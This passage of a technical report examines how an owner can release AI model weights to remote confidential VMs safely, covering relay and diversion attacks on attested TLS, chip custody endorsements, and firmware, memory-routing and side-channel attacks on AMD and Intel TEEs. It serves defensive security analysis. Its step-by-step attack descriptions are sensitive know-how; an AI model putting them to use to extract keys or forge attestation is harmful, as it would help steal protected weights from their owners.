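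The same attack works with old platform firmware, so the policy also needs a minimum firmware version. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, for example, specifies version 1.55 or later of AMD's SEV-SNP firmware. A higher minimum takes effect only at the next key release or lease renewal, so a VM with a permanent key can keep running on the old firmware.

### What changing the keys can do

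Key rotation, the regular replacement of keys, limits how much one stolen key can decrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key. They also warn that large models could exceed a cipher's safe limit. With random nonces, the AES-GCM standard allows 2³² encryptions per key. Encrypting a 1 TB model in 1 GB pieces takes 1,000 encryptions, so one key can encrypt the whole model about 4.3 million times. In 4,096-byte pieces, the model takes about 244 million encryptions, and the owner would have to change the key after encrypting it 17 times.

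Rotating the data key works best when the owner releases a new model version, because a thief with the old key can't decrypt it. Rotation doesn't protect existing copies of the old version. The owner can also give each recipient a separate data key, which lets it cut off one recipient without affecting the others and trace a leaked key to its source. But every recipient's file contains the same weights, so a thief needs to decrypt only one file to get them.

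## How does the owner know which machine receives the key?

A measurement identifies software, and any number of machines can run the same software. An owner that approves version 4 of a loader approves it on every up-to-date TDX server, unless its policy also specifies particular machines. If the release protocol doesn't check that the connection ends at the machine that produced the quote, the data key may go to a different machine.

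### Relaying genuine evidence

In a *relay attack*, an attacker answers a request for evidence with evidence from another machine. Suppose the owner connects to the attacker's ordinary server, believing it to be a confidential VM, and the evidence covers only the owner's nonce.

1. The owner sends a fresh nonce and asks for a quote.
2. The attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine confidential VM that is running the approved loader.
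3. The VM returns a quote that includes the nonce, and the attacker forwards it to the owner.
4. The owner finds nothing wrong with the quote and sends the data key over the connection, which ends at the attacker's server.

The nonce rules out an old quote, but this quote is only seconds old. It comes from the wrong machine.

The verifier's check on the public key is meant to stop this. In Li and colleagues' system, a TLS connection that uses the attacker's own key fails the check. The attacker can still relay the encrypted traffic to the VM unchanged but cannot read it, because the decryption keys stay inside the VM. The defence fails if the VM's private key leaks.

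### Seven ways to bind evidence to a connection

*Attested TLS* protocols combine attestation with a TLS connection. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested whether these protocols prevent relay attacks. The team used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

A TLS connection starts with a handshake. The client and server each send half of a key exchange, and both use it to compute a shared secret. The server then sends a certificate and signs the conversation so far with the matching private key. Finally, both sides derive the keys that will encrypt the application's data. In *intra-handshake attestation*, the server also sends its evidence during the handshake. The team examined seven values that the server could put in the report data to bind this evidence to the connection.

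| | Value in the report data | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI service, as of July 2026 |
| 2 | Separate attestation nonce | – |
| 3 | Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | – |
| 4 | Server's public key | – |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
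| 7 | Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An IETF draft, since withdrawn |

All seven allowed relay attacks. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an unfinished draft for the IETF, that to prevent these attacks, evidence must cover a secret shared by the two ends of the connection. None of the seven values includes such a secret.

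Adding such a secret during the handshake is difficult because the keys for application data depend on the whole handshake up to the server's last message, including the evidence. Those keys don't exist yet when the evidence is created, so the evidence can cover at most the earlier keys that encrypt the handshake itself. The researchers call this level 2 binding and consider it too weak, because the client sends its secrets, such as a decryption key, encrypted with the application keys (level 3).

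### What the attacker needs

An attacker can pass off its own server as the genuine VM when the evidence covers only a nonce, provided it has a position on the network and access to a genuine VM that will answer. The recipient of the weights has both. If the evidence covers the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which lets it sign the handshake as the VM while its own server holds the application keys.

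OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, a threat-intelligence entry, lists physical access and advanced side-channel or transient-execution attacks as ways to obtain the private key. Transient-execution attacks exploit a processor's predictions about what to compute next. Sardar and colleagues add several ways that don't require a laboratory. The private key might leak through a bug in the loader, or somebody outside the VM might have generated it and installed it at start-up. A VM with a poor source of randomness might also generate a guessable key. They cite a flaw that made AMD's Zen 5 processors sometimes return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, though they don't claim that it broke any attested TLS product.

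The flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential-computing platform, is listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to *CVE-2026-33697*, the flaw affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both Intel and AMD hardware. Sardar and colleagues compare this score with those of hardware attacks, most of which are below 6, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is unfair to the protocol because some more damaging attacks have no score. TEE.fail does far more damage than a relay, but it is unscored because chip makers exclude physical attacks.

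Their count of 14 published advisories also overstates the number of separate flaws. Three entries record the same Cocos AI flaw in different databases, and another concerns Contrast's failure to detect some substituted software images. The central result is better supported. It passed peer review for ESORICS 2026, a security conference, and according to the draft, several IETF participants reproduced it independently.

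### How the makers and the IETF responded

The team reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025 and received an acknowledgement that December. Cocos AI published its advisory in March 2026 and then redesigned the protocol. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic write that the new version achieves level 2 binding and formally mitigates the flaw. Sardar's team would still consider this insufficient. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, each with a severity of 9.1. According to one, Cocos AI's software could accept AMD evidence with empty report data, and such evidence isn't bound to any key.

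Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast in July. The September draft still lists Contrast as vulnerable, but OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (27 September 2026) limits the problem to versions before 1.16.0, which suggests that Edgeless has since released a fix. Privasys, another vendor, published its main advisories on 3 September and moved two of its libraries to a different protocol the next day. The Consortium's prototype is now archived. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* identifies the affected Meta system as Private Processing. The draft's timeline of acknowledgements has no entry for Meta.

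Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, accepts the finding but argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or attestation itself. That is correct, so a better protocol can fix the problem without new chips.

The IETF's SEAT working group (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) is working on such a protocol. An IETF area director asked for an exhaustive study of intra-handshake attestation, and Sardar presented the results to the group in March 2026. The main intra-handshake draft was withdrawn in July. Its successor uses a new binding value and adds post-handshake attestation, but Sardar and colleagues say that the handshake part still allows relays.

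They prefer *post-handshake attestation*, which Sardar (2026) describes in slides for an IETF meeting. The two sides complete an ordinary TLS handshake, the client asks for proof, and the server replies with a signed message containing its evidence. The application keys already exist by then, so the evidence can cover a value derived from the same session. The client can also ask again later, which would suit a lease. Sardar co-wrote the proposal, which the abstract of his talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes as still undergoing formal analysis.

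Changing an established service's TLS software can be difficult. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which adds attestation for each connection without changing the application, its certificates or its TLS library. The paper's tests used confidential VMs on processors from the Chinese company Hygon, not Intel or AMD.

### Does the result apply to key release?

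Sardar and colleagues limit their claims to the arrangement in the ProVerif model, where a TLS server attests to a client. Li and colleagues' design fits that model because the owner connects to the VM as a client, and the design's report data resembles the sixth method in the table. A thief with the VM's private TLS key could therefore probably take over the connection and receive the data key.

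Trustee reverses the roles, so the VM is the client. An impostor broker would receive only evidence. The real broker encrypts the secret to the VM's public key, so someone relaying the messages can't read it.

But Trustee's protection also depends on one private key. If that key leaks, the thief can decrypt a recording of the broker's reply, even if the evidence is bound to a session. A TLS connection that ends inside the VM adds a second barrier, because the thief would also need that session's keys. The risk of a leak is another reason to use a temporary key pair. A key installed at start-up and reused for months gives an attacker much longer to steal it, and one theft is enough to collect later releases on another machine.

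### An identical machine in the wrong building

Even a perfect binding shows only that the key goes to the VM that produced the quote. In a *diversion attack*, two genuine TEEs run the same software on different machines, and the attacker steers the connection to the one the client didn't intend.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura found this weakness in Intel's RA-TLS and in an IETF proposal (*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, 2026). Both send attestation evidence in place of an ordinary certificate, so the client learns what the server is running but no longer learns whose server it is. Intel's 2018 design put the evidence in the certificate to minimise changes to TLS software, according to *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018).

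Sardar (2025) distinguishes diversion within a data centre from diversion to another data centre. An owner of weights may not care which server in a guarded building receives the key, but would care a great deal if the key went to a server in the recipient's workshop, where equipment costing about $1,000 can extract an attestation key.

Suppose a recipient tells the owner that the model will run on server A at a hosting company. The recipient also owns server B, an identical machine in its workshop. The recipient extracts B's attestation key and uses it to forge a quote for the approved loader. The forged quote passes all six of the verifier's checks because none of them concerns location. To close this gap, the owner needs a *custody endorsement*, a signed statement of who physically controls a particular chip or server.

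### A list of known chips

The owner can record the identity of server A's processor and refuse all others. Intel's certificate for each platform contains a unique number, the PPID, and AMD's reports have a similar field called CHIP_ID. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that this check works even against a stolen attestation key, because the chip maker's certificates tie the key to the chip it came from, so a quote forged with B's key still carries B's number.

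Besides checking the list, the owner must check that the quote is bound to the VM's public key. Otherwise, the recipient could run the real loader on machine A and relay A's quote to set up a connection that ends at machine B. The quote would pass the check against the list because it does come from A.

Collecting the numbers is harder than checking them. If the owner asks the recipient for server A's number, the recipient can send server B's instead, so someone the owner trusts has to read the number from the machine itself. This is practical for a handful of servers that stay in place, but much less so for a cloud that moves VMs among thousands of machines.

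A listed chip may also have been compromised before it was registered. An attacker could extract a server's attestation key and then sell the server to the hosting company, which would register it in good faith. Sakurai excludes compromised supply chains from the threat model but suggests that the new owner reset the platform's identity before using it.

### Evidence signed by the cloud operator

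Some cloud operators themselves attest that an enclave runs in their cloud. AWS signs Nitro's evidence, so an owner who checks it to identify the software also confirms that the enclave runs on AWS.

On Azure, a verifier has more to do:

1. It checks the Intel or AMD evidence, which identifies Microsoft's paravisor.
2. It checks a second quote, from the paravisor's virtual TPM, for the customer's operating system.
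3. It confirms that the report data in the hardware evidence links the two quotes.
4. It follows the virtual TPM's certificate to a Microsoft root, which shows that the VM runs in Azure.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google has no equivalent for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP VMs. Google does sign tokens for Confidential Space, a managed service that runs customers' containers. According to the post, Google was working on linking TDX quotes to its own machines and might finish by mid-2026. Sakurai's September survey of custody mechanisms lists none from Google.

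AMD's VLEK can serve a similar purpose, because a report signed with it shows which cloud provider received the VLEK. Smaller hosting companies and owners of weights are unlikely to qualify for one.

### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) lets any operator make such a statement about its own machines.

1. The operator reads the platform instance ID (PIID) from each server. This number also appears in the Intel certificate that accompanies the server's quotes.
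2. The operator signs a statement that includes the PIID and gives it to verifiers.
3. The verifier checks the quote as usual, then checks the operator's signature and confirms that the two PIIDs match.

In the example, the hosting company would endorse A but not B. If the company later resets A, the server receives a new PIID and the old endorsement stops working. Resetting would also help with second-hand servers, because a quote forged with a key stolen before the reset would carry the old PIID.

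In the early summer of 2026, the Ritual employee's post described POE's tools as unreleased. According to Sakurai, Intel now ships POE as part of DCAP, its software for producing and checking quotes. For POE to be useful, hosting companies still have to sign endorsements and verifiers have to demand them. The post predicted that operators would wait until Intel put the endorsement inside the quote, so that they wouldn't have to build a separate system to distribute it.

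POE covers only Intel platforms. Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors, using certificates that an organisation signs for its own chips. The organisation can revoke a certificate when it sells or loses a server, without waiting for the chip maker. In tests on Google and Azure machines, the additional check took about 5 milliseconds. The Arm version ran only in emulation because no production hardware was available. TEE Anchor is a prototype from a company that works on confidential computing, and its Intel version relies on the PPID. Sakurai leaves for future work the use of identifiers that an organisation can reset.

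### Data Center Execution Assurance

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way to link a VM to a building, called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It uses the server's security chip, the TPM, as a second source of evidence alongside the processor.

1. The cloud provider certifies the TPM in each of its servers.
2. When a server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the firmware, boot loader and hypervisor and records the results in the TPM.
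3. The confidential VM produces a TDX quote, and a virtual TPM linked to the server's own TPM produces a second quote.
4. The verifier follows one chain of certificates to Intel and the other to the provider.
5. It then checks that the two quotes describe the same VM. The TDX register RTMR[1] and TPM registers 2 to 5, for instance, both cover the VM's kernel and start-up options.

Server B would fail at the fourth step because the provider never certified its TPM. On a dedicated server, DCEA also lets the owner check the hypervisor, which a TDX quote doesn't cover. Rezabek and colleagues implemented DCEA on dedicated TDX servers at Google. They also give a proof that it works even if the host's software is malicious, assuming the provider protects its machines and certifies only its own TPMs.

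DCEA depends on more parts than a chip list does. A flaw in the TPM can break the link, and Sakurai points to TPM-Fail, an earlier attack that needed no physical access. If the link fails, the owner still has the ordinary TDX guarantees. DCEA doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which has no runtime registers to compare with the TPM's. Sakurai also objects to the 300 to 550 millisecond delay for a TPM quote. The delay hardly matters for weights, because the owner releases a key only when a server starts or renews a lease.

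### The Proof of Cloud registry

An operator may be unwilling to sign anything. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project despite sharing its name with Rezabek and colleagues' paper, has outsiders vouch for the hardware instead. Several independent organisations jointly maintain an append-only registry that links chip identities to places. A new entry needs a majority vote. The plan has three levels:

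- **Level 1:** people visit the site and confirm that a particular chip is under a particular provider's control.
- **Level 2:** the server proves its location cryptographically, using DCEA.
- **Level 3:** the alliance monitors the hardware continuously.

Only level 1 was in operation when the Ritual employee assessed the project. The project's website could check quotes, but outsiders couldn't search the registry. Sakurai's later paper describes lists of approved and revoked chips that verifiers fetch from a central database. It also describes tamper-evident radio tags as one way to register a machine, but doesn't report that level 2 or 3 has launched. Sending witnesses to every server is slow, which would be a serious obstacle for a large cloud but a small one for an owner shipping a valuable model to a dozen machines.

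A visit shows where the chip was that day. If the recipient can move the server the following week, the owner needs a way to detect the move.

### Does this bring the operator back?

Confidential computing was supposed to let the owner stop trusting the operator, but with every one of these endorsements the owner still has to trust someone's word about the building where the machine is kept. A reader of the Ritual employee's post asked whether its message was simply "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?"

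The author replied that the two kinds of trust address different threats. Current TEEs can't protect a secret from someone who has the physical machine, and a custody endorsement shows that a suspected attacker doesn't have the machine. The hardware still keeps out other customers and an intruder in the operator's software. Rezabek and colleagues similarly argue that a cloud provider opening its own servers to steal from customers would risk far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

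This reply is persuasive when the recipient rents a machine from a large provider. It is weaker if the provider develops competing models, and it doesn't cover a provider that acts under legal orders.

The Ritual employee uses the example of national security letters, US government demands for records that can forbid the company to tell its customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023, so secret demands are routine. But handing over records is a much smaller step than altering a server's firmware, so the figure doesn't show that governments routinely order providers to tamper with enclaves. The employee also suggests that a government could combine a cloud operator's control of the host with signing keys obtained from Intel or AMD, but labels the part about the keys speculative.

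An owner worried about such orders has to choose a jurisdiction it can accept, and preferably only one. Each operator that runs the full model is another place where a government could obtain the weights, so spreading the model across several countries increases the risk. Using more operators does help to detect wrong answers, since one honest operator is enough to expose a discrepancy.

Custody endorsements help least when the recipient runs the model in its own building. A hospital or ministry could sign a valid POE for its servers, but it would be vouching for itself, the party the owner wants to keep away from the weights. The owner could insist that the server stay with a hosting company the recipient doesn't control, and accept only that company's endorsement. If the recipient insists on keeping the machine, the owner knows who has custody of it, but the safety of the weights then depends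 entirely on how well the hardware resists someone who can open the case.

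## What can an attacker who controls the host's software do?

A confidential VM is meant to withstand an attacker who controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the firmware that starts the server. A recipient of the weights that has its own server controls all three. Researchers repeatedly broke the protection of confidential VMs in 2025 and 2026 without opening a server, mostly on AMD processors.

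An attacker who can read the VM's memory can take the data key, or the weights while the loader is decrypting them. An attacker who can forge attestation evidence can do as much damage, because the key release service will then send the data key to a program the attacker chooses. Side channels have so far been less dangerous to an owner of weights, because they usually reveal facts about a model, such as its structure or the length of its answers, rather than the weights themselves.

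### Fabricked and AMD's memory table

SEV-SNP keeps the hypervisor out of guest memory with the *reverse map table* (RMP), which records the owner of each 4 KiB page of memory and what that owner may do with it. The hardware checks the table whenever anything accesses main memory. The table is itself in main memory, so it needs entries that protect its own pages, which AMD's secure processor writes when SEV-SNP starts.

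*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows how to divert those writes. An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon, and an interconnect called the Infinity Fabric routes memory requests between them. The secure processor sets the routing rules for main memory, and the start-up firmware can't change them. But the firmware sets the rules for attached devices, and those rules take precedence. Malicious firmware can therefore assign the table's addresses to a device, and the secure processor's writes go there. Start-up finishes normally, but the real table lacks the entries that should keep the hypervisor out.

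The ETH Zurich team then switched on debugging in a victim's VM and forged attestation reports, and SEV-SNP detected neither. With a forged report, a recipient could run its own program instead of the approved loader and still show the approved measurement. The report would contain the owner's real nonce and the secure processor would sign it with its genuine key, so all six of the verifier's checks would pass.

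The attacker has to control the hypervisor and the start-up firmware but doesn't need physical access. A recipient with its own server can control both, unlike a customer who rents a VM. AMD's threat model already treats the hypervisor and this firmware as untrusted.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the advisory for this flaw (CVE-2025-54510), lists fixes released in November and December 2025 for four series of EPYC server processors. AMD rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10 and mentions only a risk to integrity, meaning unauthorised changes. The score includes no loss of confidentiality, but Schlüter and colleagues could read the victim's memory at will, so an owner of weights should treat the flaw as more serious than its score suggests.

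### More attacks on the secure processor

Fabricked is one of at least five attacks on how the secure processor uses main memory. The first, *RMPocalypse* (2025), affected every AMD generation with SEV-SNP (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5). It exploited poor coordination between the main cores and the secure processor during the setup of the reverse map table.

Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, tricked the secure processor into changing settings on the chip. According to XCA, the website for this series of attacks, they could then switch off the protection that stops attached devices from reading a VM's memory. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack in which the secure processor and the main cores read different contents from the same memory. The attack let a malicious hypervisor read and write inside a VM that had passed attestation.

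The newest attack is Mior, which The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported on 13 November. The ETH Zurich team again redirected the secure processor's writes, this time to the memory of a graphics card under the team's control. The team believes the secure processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the expected values. The team then read and wrote a VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the team copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, and the malicious VM's reports then described the harmless software.

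XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, although it needs a PCIe device such as a graphics card, which servers built to run large models normally have. The team tested one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135, and thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors may also be affected. AMD lists corrected secure-processor firmware dated 12 August and planned to give server makers a full platform update in December.

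Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked, so the fix for Fabricked doesn't stop it. AMD lets the motherboard's firmware configure much of the routing and relies on the secure processor to check the result. As long as a trusted component depends on settings from an untrusted one, researchers will probably keep finding gaps in the check.

*SKYFALL* (CVE-2026-40671), by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, reads data that a VM has left in the processor's cache, without altering the table. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM whose kernel it had modified to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. It says a real attacker could advance an unmodified VM in small steps to the same point. The data key for a model's weights could be vulnerable in the same way. A loader that erases the key after use leaves less time for the attack, but the recipient can restart the VM and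 try again. AMD lists a microcode fix, also dated 12 August, and planned to send server makers the platform update in November.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz et al.) demonstrates an attack that tampers with the stack pointer, which tells a program where its working data is. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack can recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature, or let the attacker run code in the VM's kernel. A stolen private key could enable the relay attacks on attested TLS. AMD released microcode fixes for StackWarp in July and October 2025.

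### The root seed of an older AMD processor

In attacks like Fabricked and Mior, the secure processor signs a false report, but the attacker never obtains its signing key. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) went further and extracted the secret from which an EPYC 7003 (Milan) processor derives all its signing keys.

The chip's permanent boot code hashes this secret, the root seed, many times, with fewer hashes for newer firmware. In simplified form:

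seed for version v = root seed, hashed 255 − v times

Firmware version 24 receives the root seed after it has been hashed 231 times, and version 23 receives it after 232 hashes. Version 24 can calculate the older value by hashing once more, but version 23 can't feasibly calculate the newer one because it would have to reverse a hash. An attacker who takes over old firmware can sign only as old firmware, so a verifier that requires version 24 will reject the report.

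The scheme fails if the root seed leaks, because anyone with the seed can calculate the key for any firmware version. Shen and Qin could forge reports even for firmware that AMD hadn't released yet.

The attack reaches the seed in two stages. The first, MilanLaunchy, uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. Milan's boot code checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware but doesn't check the decrypted result, so an attacker who tampers with the decryption key can change what runs. AMD can't alter the boot code, and the chip still accepts old firmware. In 2021 AMD responded by raising the firmware version number, so that an attacker using the flaw would get only the keys of outdated firmware.

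The second stage, BadFuse, defeats that remedy. The chip stops firmware from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but not from writing to fuses. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this. An attacker can make the chip accept their own firmware labelled as version 255, whose seed is the root seed, or can work out the seed by observing how changes to the fuses affect the derived key.

To use MilanLaunchy, an attacker needs administrator control of the host and a way to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which the server's remote-management controller can provide. Shen and Qin tested the EPYC 7413. The attack doesn't work on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors because they also check the decrypted firmware. Earlier researchers extracted the same seed by physical means, but MilanLaunchy can be carried out entirely in software.

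AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. This reasoning is weak because AMD's fix for the old vulnerability worked only as long as the root seed stayed secret, and BadFuse reveals that seed.

An owner of weights should therefore refuse Milan processors held by a recipient, whatever firmware they report. The verifier can easily reject them because AMD certifies each processor family through a separate intermediate key. A cloud provider's VLEK is no safer on Milan, since AMD delivers it over a channel that the VCEK protects. If the owner has to use Milan, it could accept only listed chips that have always been in the custody of an operator it trusts.

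### Does Intel TDX do better?

Researchers have published fewer attacks of this kind on TDX, but this is weak evidence that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study how Intel checks its interconnect, but the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, so they turned to AMD, which publishes more documentation and source code. When researchers have tried the same method on both TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, it has sometimes worked on both. In 2024, SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* described Heckler, which used malicious interrupts against both.

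A TDX flaw disclosed in February 2026 affects live migration, the transfer of a running VM from one server to another. Readers' comments on OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, quote the site's report of an audit that found six vulnerabilities in TDX. The migration flaw let the host replace a VM's attributes just after TDX had checked them. The attributes include the debug flag, so replacing them could give the host access to the VM's memory.

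The attacker only has to administer the host, and can start a migration at any time. A recipient of weights could therefore wait until the owner had checked the quote and sent the data key. Before releasing a key, the owner should compare the server's TDX module version with Intel's advisory for the flaw. The owner can also refuse any VM that permits migration, which TDX records in the quote's attributes. A server that holds valuable weights seldom needs to move them to another machine while running.

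### Code hidden in configuration tables

BadAML exploits the fact that an operating system expects the host to describe the machine, and it doesn't break the processor's protection. At start-up, the hypervisor gives the VM a set of ACPI tables, which list devices and specify how to manage power. The tables can include small programs in a language called AML, and the VM's kernel runs them.

According to Shen and Qin's summary of the 2025 attack by Takekoshi and colleagues, the launch attestation doesn't cover these tables, so a malicious host can use AML to inject code into the VM's kernel. The host then controls a program inside the TEE that can read the data key and the weights. The attestation report is genuine and the measurement is correct, but the measurement doesn't include the injected code.

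The attacker needs to control only the hypervisor. Whether the attack works depends mainly on the VM's software, so the owner can't rely on a chip firmware update to prevent it. Shen and Qin recommend using SEV-SNP's privilege levels to separate parts of the VM from one another. The owner could also build fixed tables into the measured image, or have the measured firmware hash the host's tables and reject any with an unknown hash. Any other input that the VM runs or interprets needs to be built in or checked in the same way.

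### What side channels reveal

Even if the hardware works correctly, the host can still watch the VM from outside, and it may see the encrypted memory. AMD's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Suppose a program stores the bits of a secret one after another at one address, and the host sees the ciphertexts A, B, B, A. The host can conclude that the bits were 0110 or 1001 without decrypting anything.

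Observing ciphertext is a poor way to read weights directly. The weights don't change while the model runs, so each block's ciphertext stays the same, and identical weights at different addresses have different ciphertexts. The leak comes from intermediate results, which the program keeps overwriting.

HyperTheft, an attack published in 2024, used such ciphertext traces from neural networks inside CPU TEEs to produce substitute weights that behaved much like the originals but were not an exact copy. Its targets were image classifiers, which are tiny by current standards. A trillion-weight language model is roughly 40,000 times larger than ResNet-50, a common classifier with about 26 million weights.

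Newer AMD processors offer ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. Asad and colleagues say this closes the channel on current chips, but the channel remains open on older ones and wherever the feature is off. A VM can require ciphertext hiding, so an owner should include this requirement in the release policy. The feature doesn't stop Mior, whose tests worked with it on. Someone who taps the memory bus can also still collect the ciphertext.

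Timing is harder to hide, because two programs that share hardware slow each other down, so each can tell when the other is busy. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two customers on separate GPUs in the same server. The attacker repeatedly timed its own GPU's reads from its own part of main memory. When the victim's GPU wrote to many pages of main memory, those reads slowed by about 80 nanoseconds.

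A language model that keeps some of its data in main memory causes this slowdown for as long as it generates an answer. Song and colleagues used the slowdown's duration to estimate each answer's length. On five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the estimates ranked answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). If a model's refusals were shorter than its other answers, the attacker could also tell whether it had refused a request, with up to 95.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

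The attack failed on about a third of newly started victim processes. It also failed against a production vLLM setup whose transfers came in short bursts, and when the two customers used separate memory controllers. In the tests, the attack crossed the boundaries between processes, containers and user accounts, which are weaker than the boundary around a confidential VM. But the attacker was a customer with no special privileges, and a hostile administrator could observe much more.

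Song and colleagues also used the channel to send data deliberately, at 20 bits per second. This requires a cooperating program on the victim's side, such as a loader with a backdoor. At that speed, leaking a 32-byte data key takes 13 seconds:

256 bits ÷ 20 bits per second = 12.8 seconds

Sending a 1 TB model would take more than 12,000 years. Blocking the loader's network access would therefore keep it from sending out the weights, but it might still leak the key.

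A model's structure is easier to learn than its weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys attacks that reconstruct the layers of image-recognition networks from processor caches, power readings or the delays when a GPU switches between customers. A few of the surveyed attacks recover weights, but they either target specialised accelerators or use a probe that picks up a GPU's radio emissions.

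| What the attacker learns | Evidence | System tested |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and their sizes | Cache Telepathy, Leaky DNN | Image networks on shared CPUs and GPUs |
| Answer length and refusals | Song and colleagues | Language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights |
| A model's input | CipherSteal (2025) | Neural networks in a TEE |
| Substitute weights | HyperTheft | Image classifiers in a CPU TEE |
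| A large language model's weights | None of these results | Current GPU TEE |

None of these side-channel attacks recovers a large language model's weights from a current GPU TEE. The host can't read the GPU's protected memory even in encrypted form, and inferring the weights one by one is impractical because there are so many. An administrator would do better to use an attack like Mior while the loader is running. The Mior paper doesn't report stealing a language model, but it shows that the attack can read the VM's memory, where the loader has to put the data key.

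### How a patch reaches the verifier

Chip makers deal with these flaws through *TCB recovery*. They release corrected firmware with a higher version number, and verifiers then refuse anything older. AMD's advisory for Fabricked gives the minimum version of the SEV-SNP firmware that a verifier should require:

| EPYC series | Minimum version | Fix released |
|---|---|---|
| 7003 (Milan) | 29, plus a mitigation flag | 2 December 2025 |
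| 8004 and 9004 | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| 9005 | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

Suppose a recipient keeps version 4 on an EPYC 9005 server to use Fabricked. The recipient can forge the VM's measurement, but the secure processor still signs with the key for version 4. A verifier that requires version 5 rejects the report, so the recipient has to install the fix to receive the data key.

Recovery can begin only when a fix exists. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, about three months before the first fix. Until that fix, even a server with the latest firmware was vulnerable, and its attestation reports correctly showed that the firmware was up to date.

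The fix may also take months to reach a server. AMD sends platform firmware to server makers, which adapt it and pass it on to operators. Operators can load some AMD updates into a running server, but these may depend on earlier updates. According to AMD's advisory for CVE-2024-56161, an earlier microcode flaw, EPYC 9005 servers need a minimum BIOS version before they can load later microcode this way. If an owner demands every fix immediately, the recipient may have no way to comply.

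Checking the version number isn't always enough. For Milan, AMD specifies a mitigation flag as well as version 29, so a verifier that compares only versions could accept a server without the full fix. Some protections also depend on settings, such as ciphertext hiding, that the owner has to require separately.

On Milan, a recipient that has extracted its processor's root seed can also get around any minimum version requirement. It can leave the server on vulnerable firmware and sign a report that claims version 29, with the mitigation flag set.

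## What can an attacker with physical access do?

A recipient that keeps the server in its own building can open the case and attach equipment. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an *interposer*, a circuit board inserted between the processor and a memory module to observe or alter the traffic. The researchers extracted secrets from TEEs and forged attestation evidence without needing an expensive laboratory.

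### Two weaknesses in server memory encryption

An interposer reads only ciphertext, but Sakurai explains that Intel's server encryption, like AMD's, produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same address. AMD's ciphertext hiding conceals these repeats from the host's software but not from an interposer.

Repeated ciphertext is especially revealing when a program signs something. In ECDSA, a common signature method, the program picks a secret one-time number and works through it in small pieces. For each piece it fetches an entry from a table that it has prepared in memory. Suppose a piece can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and an observer saw the ciphertexts P, Q, R and S as the program filled in the four entries. If R, P and S cross the wires during the signature, the pieces are 2, 0 and 3, and the secret number is:

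(2 × 16) + (0 × 4) + 3 = 35

A real one-time number is far longer, but anyone who knows it and the resulting signature can still calculate the private signing key.

An observer learns much less about weights in this way. Intel describes the target of such attacks as "low entropy data", meaning data with so few possible values that an observer can build a dictionary of their ciphertexts. A large block of weights has too many possible values for a dictionary, so an observer would try to obtain a key instead.

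The other weakness is that the processor can't check freshness, meaning whether the data it reads is the latest version. Suppose an address holds the encrypted word "allow" and trusted firmware overwrites it with "deny". If an interposer discards the write, the old ciphertext stays in memory. The processor later decrypts it to "allow" and detects no error, because the ciphertext is genuine.

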